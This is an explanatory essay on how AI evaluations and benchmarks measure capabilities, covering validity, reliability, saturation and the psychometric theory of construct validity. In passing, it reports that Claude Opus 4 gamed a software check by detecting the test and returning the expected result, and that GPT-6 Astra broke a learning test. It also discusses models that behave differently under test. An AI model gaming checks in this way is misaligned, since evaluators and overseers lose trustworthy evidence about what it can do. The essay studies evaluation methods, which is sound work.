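# What AI evaluations measure, and the assumptions behind their tests, thresholds and conclusions

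## What did the call for a science of evals ask?

An AI evaluation, or "eval", is a test of an AI system used to support a claim about it. The claim might be that one model translates better than another or, with more at stake, that a model could not help anyone build a weapon. Researchers have used tests to compare systems since the early days of machine learning. In the 2020s, developers and governments also began using the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to apply. In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety problems, published the blog post *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*. It argued that the tests were not yet good enough for such decisions.

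### From a worry to a decision

In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 4. One test addressed the concern that a chatbot might help someone with an ordinary science degree obtain and use a biological weapon. Under its own policy, Anthropic must apply stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), once a model can give such people significant help. "Significant help" is the construct here, meaning the property that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly.

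Nobody can run an experiment in which people actually try to acquire a bioweapon, so the company tested how well they could plan to acquire one. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan. A control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps. The control group averaged 25% and the assisted group 63%. The company reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times, where uplift is the improvement in what people achieve with an AI system compared with a stated alternative. According to the company's threat analysis, the risk would stay acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 times, and the model would add significant risk at 5 times or more.

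The score was therefore on the acceptable side of the line, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. Some of the company's other biology tests had also raised concern, so it released the model under the stricter standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes this as a precaution that the company may remove or adjust if later tests show that the model is below the threshold.

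Alongside the trial, the company used a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This one had 33 questions, or items, about biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17 items, and an earlier model had beaten them on 18. The company warned that the benchmark had low reliability because people graded the answers by hand. Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement. The trial also had low reliability. Its two group averages each had a spread of plus or minus 13 points, and if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the other group's 63% would have put the uplift exactly on the 2.8 cut-off.

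Validity is how well the evidence supports people's interpretation of a score. A trial could give the same number every time and still measure only skill at writing plans. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, which also require laboratory skill, materials and persistence. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical errors, so the ratio of 2.53 compares two sets of plans that would probably all have failed. Ho and Berg examined how well tests like these capture the danger people worry about in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

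The company removed the safeguards to measure capability, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a recent capability test. AISI let two OpenAI models attack a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards switched off, and both broke in on every completed run. The institute points out that those runs do not show how the models perform with safeguards on. An episode from the Claude Opus 4 tests illustrates propensity. To get a piece of software past a check, the model wrote code that detected which check was running and returned the result that the check expected. Here the evaluator wants to know whether the model will cheat, rather than whether it knows how.

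### What Apollo found missing

Apollo Research wrote its post sixteen months before those results, with such decisions in mind. Developers had begun to write evaluations into their safety policies, and future laws might tie legal thresholds to particular tests. A decision to withhold a model could cost a company a great deal of money, and the company might fight it in court, so evaluation results would have to survive hostile scrutiny. Apollo judged that they could not, and called current practice "much more an art than a science". Small changes in the wording or layout of a prompt could change scores a lot. Better prompting methods also kept appearing, so a model's failure on a test might show only that the testers had missed the right technique.

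The call for a science of evals raised two questions. The first was whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity. Someone who tests for violent language, for example, may collect the most blatant examples and miss subtler kinds. Evaluators also have to decide whether their claim is about average or worst-case behaviour. The second question was how far anyone can trust the result. This included coverage of the possible inputs, leaks of test material, statistical significance, and the gap between what prompting and further training bring out of a model. The two questions correspond roughly to validity and reliability, but coverage is relevant to both, since a test that samples one part of a construct supports claims about that part only.

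Apollo Research then listed six things that a mature field should be able to answer about its tests:

- What precisely does the evaluation measure, and do people agree that this is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
- Does the result hold under other conditions and in other contexts?
- Does a rerun give the same result?
- Does the result come with a statistical guarantee, such as a chance below 1 in 10,000 of a bad outcome in normal use?
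- How accurately do results on current systems predict those of future ones?

The bioweapons trial meets the first half of the first question reasonably well, because its rubric defines what counts as a good plan. It covers only one kind of task, written planning, and doesn't provide the kind of guarantee described in the fifth question.

In a mature field, the post added, everyone would know in advance what follows from a given result. That is not yet the case for AI evaluations. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The company would have counted an average below 1.8 errors as a notable capability, and the group working with the model averaged 4.3. But the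 model passed the marks set for two automated virology tasks, scoring 0.81 on one where the mark was 0.80. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold. It applied strong safeguards anyway, which may well have been the right decision, though the scores did not determine it. The company added that its overall verdict of low catastrophic risk "involves judgment calls", partly because the model had saturated many of the most objective tests, scoring too high for the results to be informative.

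The post also suggested a unit of measurement, the amount of computation testers must use before a model shows a given behaviour. In the comments on the discussion forum version, *We need a science of evals*, one author sketched how this might work. Testers would use the most efficient attack they know and report how much computation it takes to make a model produce something harmful. That would put different attacks and models on one scale. The author conceded that it would guarantee nothing, since an undiscovered attack might need less computation.

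### The comparison with aircraft

Apollo Research used aviation as its example of how a field matures. In the early twentieth century, pioneers were still trying to get planes to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, manufacturers, governments and others agreed on basic standards. The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 was one landmark. After about 1960, statistical analysis began to support the standards, and regulators enforced more detailed rules.

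The history is suggestive, but aircraft testing relies on two kinds of knowledge that are easy to overlook. Engineers know much about what makes a wing fail, such as repeated bending and changes in temperature, so they can test a sample of conditions and infer how the wing will behave in the conditions between them. They also know the conditions in which the plane will fly, and they forbid flying it in any others.

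Little is known about language models that could serve as a physics of failure. The closest equivalent would be a tested theory of which underlying abilities a task draws on and how heavily. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) found no such theory behind HELM, a large and well-regarded collection of language-model benchmarks. Readers can use HELM's scores to rank models, but not to predict reliably whether a model will succeed on a new item or to explain why it failed on an old one.

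The second support is even weaker. A critic commenting on *We need a science of evals* said that a handful of variables (temperature, humidity, pressure, speed, the number of armed terrorists on board) describes most of what matters for a flight, while people use language models in settings that differ along very many dimensions. Burden explains that the number of test cases needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, five conditions with ten settings each make 100,000 combinations, and twenty such conditions make 100 billion billion.

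The critic's practical lesson from this was to control where the model operates and gather strong evidence about those settings. The safeguards on Claude Mythos Preview do something similar, using filters and access controls to limit what users can get out of the model, whatever it is able to do. But while pilots seldom try to leave an aircraft's operating range, these limits have to hold against users who are trying to get around them.

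The post's author called the critic's version of the aircraft analogy a strawman, and said the right comparison was a claim such as that, within a given temperature range, the wing material breaks on average once in ten million flight miles. This fairly describes what a mature test delivers, but it also partly concedes the objection, because the claim assumes a temperature range.

Engineering tests can fail too, when the product behaves differently under test. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024), a parallel call published two months after the post, opens with the example of Volkswagen. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's cars switched into a low-pollution mode in the laboratory and emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the US limit on the road. Unlike a wing, a car with the right software can detect that it is in a laboratory, and a language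 model at least receives the text of its test as input.

### "Reinventing the wheel"

The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter for AI evaluation researchers, applauded the initiative and added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests, has worked for a century on how to use scores to infer properties that can't be observed directly. The Stanford AIMS Lab has since written a textbook based on the premise that AI evaluation is this type of measurement problem.

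Burden, a Cambridge researcher, makes the fullest case. Most AI evaluation reports performance, the average result over the items in a test:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

where r₁ is the system's average result on the first item and N is the number of items. Suppose the items are mazes. If the tester adds more large mazes, the score drops although the system has not changed. An evaluator interested in capability would report something like the largest maze that the system solves reliably. That figure does not depend on the mix of mazes, and it allows a prediction about a maze outside the test.

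On this basis, Burden makes three criticisms of safety evals. First, they treat a capability as the mere possibility of a behaviour, when it ought to be a stable property that explains results across many tasks. Second, the label "dangerous capability" confuses an ability with a use of it, since the skills used to write malware are also used to defend against it. Third, a model may still be unsafe even if a team of testers attacks it and finds nothing. The last two points seem right, but the first is less convincing for the cases that worry safety evaluators most. If a single success could do enormous harm, they need to know whether the behaviour is possible at all, and the model's typical level of skill can be irrelevant.

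Burden admits that evaluators can't use the older tools unchanged. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test in which people complete a pattern of symbols, is a good indicator of fluid intelligence in humans. But computer programs have outscored most people on it since the 1990s without being generally intelligent. Researchers therefore have to establish the link between score and ability again for each new kind of test-taker. The historians had a point about the concepts, which Apollo could have borrowed, but much of the work of validating them for AI systems remained to be done.

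Part of the problem was that the evaluation communities hardly overlapped. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) sorts the field into several traditions with different goals, methods and research cultures, with the aim of helping researchers learn from other traditions. Some researchers have begun to do so. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes psychometric-style audits that check the people and AI models grading answers, much as one would check a measuring instrument.

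### Prediction or standard numbers

The critic who questioned the aircraft analogy worried more about prediction, which they saw as the guide to a science. Researchers could not predict which tasks a language model would manage, which methods would help it, or when a new ability would appear. The critic thought the post might leave readers wanting standardised numbers to show to "serious people", when what the field lacked was understanding. In the critic's view, the standards a field can have depend on what the things it studies turn out to be like. Burden also puts prediction first, noting that universities use admission tests because they expect the scores to help predict later success.

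In the thread under *We need a science of evals*, its author agreed with the critic that the goal was to understand models well enough to predict them, and said the post would have done more harm than good if readers mainly took away a demand for standard numbers. The critic had also suggested that alarming demonstrations might be enough to drive policy, without any proof that a model will never do something. The author replied that people will read "we ran all the evals and didn't find anything" as reassurance whatever the caveats, especially when a release depends on it, so the field should work out what such a result is worth.

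Another commenter thought the post too broad and proposed a science of capability evaluations alone. The commenter divided even the question "can the model do it?" into three: whether people could get the behaviour out of the model with today's tools, whether they could do so in a few years if its developer had published the model for anyone to download, and whether the model could do it unprompted if it were secretly pursuing aims of its own. A test that settles the first question may leave the other two open. The author accepted that the field would need such subdivisions but kept the broad title, because evaluators also need reason to trust propensity tests.

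### The programme restated

A year later, Weidinger, Raji and co-authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research, Anthropic and several universities repeated the call in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025). In their account, a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses. Its instruments give consistent results that also hold outside the laboratory, and its practitioners keep refining those instruments. They contrast this with the habit of publishing benchmarks in quick succession and expecting each to be obsolete within months.

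Apollo had concentrated on the test and its result, but Weidinger and colleagues look mostly at what happens after release. They report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. They want developers to monitor systems in use and improve earlier tests with what they learn. If monitoring showed that users often misunderstand working code written by an AI, for example, developers could start testing whether the code is readable as well as whether it runs. They take medicine and road safety as examples to follow. A US database of vaccine side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and the authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. In road safety, regulators changed what they meant by a safe car as they measured it. They began with drivers'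 mistakes, moved on to how well a car protects the people inside it, and in Europe later added pedestrians and cyclists.

All of this takes money and institutions. Running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within hours.

Weidinger and colleagues also explain why these lessons only partly apply to generative AI. Developers design it to be open-ended, which makes it hard to say what a test should target, and the same input can produce different outputs. Feedback from use is also less useful for the kind of decision that Anthropic faced, because it works where failures are frequent and survivable, as with side effects, collisions or bad legal citations. Nobody can wait for a series of bioweapons attacks to calibrate a planning exercise, so for the gravest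 concerns developers must still rely mostly on the stand-in test before release.

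## Why are most benchmarks sets of tasks that a machine can grade?

A typical benchmark is a list of questions with stored answers, and a short program reports the percentage of the model's answers that match. Few AI tests have people read and grade long written plans, as consultants did in Anthropic's bioweapons trial. Researchers came to rely on machine grading partly because of how their field developed and partly because it costs little to run.

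### Shared data and leaderboards

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt traces benchmarks to the late 1950s. The modern practice took shape later, in a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the course handout *Pre-read*, language technology had lost credibility, and the programme responded with what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the Common Task Framework. Every team works on the same task with the same data, and a fixed scoring rule determines whose system did best, so funders don't have to rely on each team's account of its own success.

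Benchmark results could set back or advance the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, DARPA's first benchmark for turning speech into text showed that the most advanced AI did no better than simpler statistical methods, and the disappointment contributed to a long slump in funding. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a test of sorting pictures into categories, and started the boom in deep learning. Benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how beating the previous best score became the main way to justify a new method.

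Machine-learning researchers broke a basic rule of statistics by putting their test data on the internet. Researchers are supposed to lock test data away, because people who can check their score as often as they like may end up fitting their system to the test. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because the field advanced even though they should have failed. According to Agenda Bookshop's summary of his book, the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models rather than the measurement of any one model. This helps explain why the field could still advance, since inflating every model's score by about the same amount does little harm to a ranking.

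Machine grading also made large comparisons practical. If a team tested 30 models on 1,000 questions and each answer took five minutes to mark, people would need 2,500 hours to mark them all, and they would have to start again with the next batch of models. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research institute Epoch AI, said on its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that human grading at that scale would once have been "ludicrous". Human grading is more practical for a few long tasks, where a single run may cost tens of thousands of dollars anyway. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked AI-written proofs by the same process they used for the contestants' proofs.

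Using human exams also reduced the work of building a benchmark, because they come with questions and an answer key. Their results are familiar too, since most people have some idea of how hard a medical licensing exam is. But a pass may not imply the same things about a model as it does about a human candidate, as Burden showed with Raven's puzzles.

### What 445 benchmarks have in common

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. An AI model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

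| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Exact matching for at least some of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Exact matching only | 40.7% |
| An AI model as judge for at least some of the scoring | 17.1% |
| Human ratings for at least some of the scoring | 13.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Convenience sampling, alone or with other methods | 39.3% |
| Random sampling, alone or with other methods | 17.1% |
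| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence of validity | 53.4% |

Exact matching gives credit only if the answer is the same as the stored one. Convenience sampling, which means taking items because they are easy to get, was used alone in 12.3% of the benchmarks and combined with other methods in another 27.0%.

Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. A benchmark for "harmlessness", for example, can have a precise scoring rule even though researchers disagree about what the word means.

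The figure for evidence of validity is generous, because it includes articles that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including some used in release decisions. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain the large gap between exact matching and human ratings.

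### What a percentage takes for granted

Treating a model's 70% score on a mathematics benchmark as a measure of its mathematical ability requires at least four assumptions.

One assumption is that the items represent a wider domain. AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems many AI developers have used as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that results on these problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Random sampling would help, but it requires a definition of the whole domain, and nobody has one for something like "reasoning".

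A plain percentage also gives each item equal weight, though nothing in mathematics determines the right weighting. The LessWrong post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* illustrates this with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About a seventh of the problems are in Tier 4, which is harder than Tiers 1 to 3. According to the post, one model had solved roughly 40% of the lower tiers and 20% of Tier 4, while another had solved 60% and 5%. With one point per problem, the second model leads by about 52% to 37%. If Tier 4 counted for two thirds of the score, the first would lead by about 27% to 23%.

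The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a model gains 20 points on a set of 300 problems, it has solved 60 more of them. That could reflect a broad improvement, or one new skill that applies to 60 similar problems. The post's author concludes that such scores can roughly rank models but can't show how far apart they are. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people judge each other's exam results by percentages, and that these are at least a passable guide to who should do which job.

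The answer key also has to be right. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later Epoch released a new version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. FrontierMath gives one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, so a model that solved a problem got no credit if the key was wrong.

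Other benchmarks have similar faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect the instructions, software and grading rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety, where marking often depends on AI judges or complicated rubrics. One typical fault is a prompt that asks the model to "sort the records" when the grading program accepts only descending order. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that many apparent failures by AI agents were caused by faults in the benchmark, including scripts that rejected valid alternative solutions.

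The 25.7% is probably too high. When Wang and colleagues compared their auditor's reports with known faults in two scientific benchmarks, only 41% and 50% of the reports were clear matches, although the auditor also missed some real faults. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports a much lower estimate by researchers, that 5% of the benchmarks they evaluated could have serious flaws. But even a moderate number of errors can matter. After Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks from two popular coding benchmarks, average performance rose by 9.9% and 9.6%, and some models changed rank. Faulty items don't always hurt every model equally, which limits Hardt's defence of benchmarks as rankings.

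Finally, a correct answer has to show the intended ability. In one kind of language test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In 2018, researchers found that crowd workers had left systematic patterns in the sentences they wrote for two well-known tests of this kind. A model could use these patterns to guess the answer without working out how the sentences were related. A model can also answer correctly from memory. Models have done significantly worse on newly written problems like those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

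### How the scoring rule shapes the finding

Even when a benchmark's items are sound, its scoring rule can determine what researchers appear to discover. For example, if a problem takes 20 steps and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets each step right with probability p will answer correctly with probability p²⁰, assuming its mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy per step | Correct final answers |
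|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A test with partial credit for each step would show a modest rise from 90% to 99%, while an all-or-nothing test would show a jump from 12% to 82%. It would also hide almost all of the progress from 70% to 80% in per-step accuracy.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute over "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. As models grew, scores on some tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, had stayed near the bottom and then risen sharply. People concerned about safety took notice because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

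In a 2023 reply, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps came mostly from the researchers' choice of scoring rule. Exact matching made gradual improvement look sudden. When they gave partial credit for the same kind of output, the improvement looked smooth.

The reply weakens the idea that something inside the models had changed abruptly. The jump still matters, because people often need the whole answer. A phone number with nine of its ten digits right is useless, and so is a plan that fails at its last step. Forecasters should track accuracy on the steps while the final score is still near zero, but this works only if testers can identify the steps. The simple formula also fails when a model corrects its own mistakes, as many now do.

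### Why designers keep replacing benchmarks

A benchmark can't rank models if they all pass or all fail. Designers who want their test to last therefore choose tasks that current models mostly get wrong. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions. Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out, and that a later one, Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%.

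Selecting tasks this way makes it harder to say what the score represents. The items are a sample of what AI could not do on a certain date, which may be quite different from the work people care about. Some hobby benchmarks consist of little more than quirks, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies and found that commercial competition often leads developers to put record scores ahead of broader social concerns.

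Once a benchmark is popular, developers work to raise their models' scores on it until the leading models all score about the same. Programs now read the handwritten digits of MNIST, once used to test new methods, with about 99.87% accuracy. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Experts tested one another's questions to make sure that a chemistry question was hard even for a physicist. The leading models still reached the point of scoring about the same on it in about two years.

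Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models are near the highest level anyone has reached and the differences between them could be due to chance. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they calculated:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which is roughly how much that difference would vary by chance. S runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, with S at 0.7 or above.

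That count depends heavily on how the formula treats test length. Scores on longer tests are less subject to chance, but the formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%, S is 0.93 (very high) when the test is treated as 20 questions, but 0.24 (low) when all 400 are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are.

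Among the 60 benchmarks, older ones tended to be more saturated, but the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula used to measure saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks did so. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

When models saturate a benchmark, designers respond by making something harder. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the recipe that many of them had followed: text questions, answers that are easy to grade, and problems that experts can solve in a few hours but AI can't. It calls this recipe obsolete and suggests dropping one of its requirements. A benchmark might use images, set much longer tasks, rely on human judges, or ask for things that no human knows how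 to do. Epoch has built a set of mathematics problems that were unsolved when it posed them, but for which a program can check a proposed solution.

Adamczewski tried longer tasks in MirrorCode, where a model must rebuild an existing program by reading its documentation and watching how it behaves. Larger programs can make the tasks harder, and they range from ten lines of code to millions. Even so, models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Other researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, which keep adding examples that the latest models fail. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress under this method can stall after a few rounds. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks developers know much better how to raise scores than how to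 create meaningful tests at the frontier.

### The case for simple benchmarks

Even when a benchmark is saturated, a near-perfect score is good evidence that models can do that kind of task, provided the questions are sound. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, recommends interpreting scores literally. He says that a model with a high score on GPQA can answer self-contained science questions of that sort, and that the test was never going to show how much the model would help a working scientist. Adamczewski found this harder to accept, since in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA to affect the economy far more than such models did.

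Narrow tests can also provide evidence about broad questions. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists several, including how far some developers lag behind others, whether AI can do AI research, and why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Another is whether models can only do what they have practised in training. On MirrorCode, models did nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones, which is evidence against the strongest version of that view.

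Models may also be able to learn from experience after their release, in which case tests before release could underestimate them. Epoch had models play a long board game repeatedly to see if they improved. As of August 2026, they had shown little sign of improvement. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break the test.

Simple benchmarks are quick to build as well. At a team retreat, Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI models the manual, and asked them at which step each part is first used. The best models got about 40% right. One person can make a test like this within a week, so it matters less if models soon master it.

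A benchmark with definite answers is also relatively easy to check. Epoch could correct most of the faulty FrontierMath problems because each one has an answer that mathematicians can work out again. AI has made such checks cheap, and Tu and colleagues used it to audit 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, which publicly rates benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge. Epoch has a stake in these reviews because it builds benchmarks itself. It discloses alongside FrontierMath's scores that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

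## Does a benchmark measure the property it is named after?

A benchmark can have sound questions and a correct answer key and still measure something other than its name suggests. Many developers report a new model's accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, as evidence about bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked dozens of models by that accuracy. The ranking was closer to the models' ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests.

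A benchmark's name affects what people conclude from a score. Most people expect someone who reasons well to cope with a mathematical problem or a complicated legal case, and probably to have a good memory too. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people expect the same of a model when they hear that it can "reason". Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property its users have in mind, and psychologists have argued about how to establish it since the 1950s.

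### What makes a test valid?

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of how to tell whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Some tests are easy to check because an outcome or a list defines what the tester cares about. For example, a teacher can test spelling by sampling words from the syllabus. But no single outcome or list defines anxiety, so psychologists have to check an anxiety test by looking at how its scores relate to many other things.

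Suppose students who score high on a test also sweat more when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety, but it may just as well measure academic ambition. Further studies then show that the scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.) We would expect this pattern if the test measured anxiety, but not if it measured ambition.

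Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws behind such predictions a nomological network. The laws can connect constructs to one another, constructs to observable things, or observable things to one another. On this view, explaining what anxiety is means stating the laws that involve it. A measure can become more trusted than the standard it was first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched their sense of touch, but they now trust thermometers over touch because the readings fit physical laws much better.

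Two checks follow from the network. Convergent validity means a test agrees with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity means it agrees less with tests of different constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both checks to mathematics benchmarks. If several of these benchmarks share a signal that other tests lack, evaluators have better grounds for attributing a model's results to its mathematical ability and for predicting its results on related tasks.

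Correlations can also put rough limits on a test's validity, because the square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Say a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36%. Together, the two correlations leave a wide range for the true share, from 36% to 84%.

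Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, rather than to the test itself. The same result can support one claim and not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

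Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

The two views differ when good evidence turns out to be misleading. Suppose many studies support reading a certain score as "honesty", and researchers later discover that no single trait of that kind exists. Messick would say that people had good grounds for the interpretation until that discovery. Borsboom and colleagues would say that the test was never valid, even while the evidence seemed to support it. Messick also counts the social effects of using a test as part of the evidence about its validity, while the causal definition leaves them out.

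In practice they agree on more than this suggests. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how a property produces the answers, instead of collecting correlations with other properties. Messick thought such studies were possibly the most illuminating evidence. Shepard (2016), whose account of validity is broader, rejects the idea that a simple definition is better because it is simple, but agrees that researchers need a theory of how test-takers arrive at their answers.

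Freiesleben thinks that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. The causal definition would require evidence that something corresponding to "reasoning" exists inside a model, and researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as performing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick's account requires evaluators to justify their interpretations but gives them little help in working out what reasoning is. Cronbach and Meehl's network would help with that, and it is easier to build for models than for people because evaluators can give one model any number of tests.

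Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities and revise it where models differ from people. This would keep the words close to their everyday meanings, but the theory may suit machines as badly as Raven's puzzles do. *Validity*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, combines the other two accounts. It uses the causal condition to define validity and Messick's approach to gather evidence for it. This seems sensible, since a definition can be right even when nobody can yet confirm that a test meets it.

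### From a concept to a number

A concept has to be defined precisely before anyone can check whether a test measures it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science that separates four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. They apply it to AI-generated text that demeans social groups.

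The background concept includes everything that people might mean by "demeaning", for every group. To systematise it, evaluators choose which groups and meanings to include. They might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text by patterns that researchers have described, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Finally, they decide how to combine the patterns into a score. The simplest score is the number of times the patterns occur, so a reply that twice likened people over 40 to worn-out machines and once called them a disease would get a 3.

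The evaluators build instruments only after that. They could ask linguists, members of the groups or crowd workers to mark the patterns, which would require written guidelines, training and a way of combining the marks. The measurements are the numbers people get by applying these instruments to a sample of the system's replies.

Keeping the levels apart helps to locate mistakes. If the list of patterns leaves out slurs, the definition is at fault. People with disabilities may object that the list also leaves out calling them "inspirational". A bug that drops one of the patterns from the total is a fault in the instrument. Someone could also dispute the use of simple addition, because it treats a crude insult and a mild comparison as equally demeaning.

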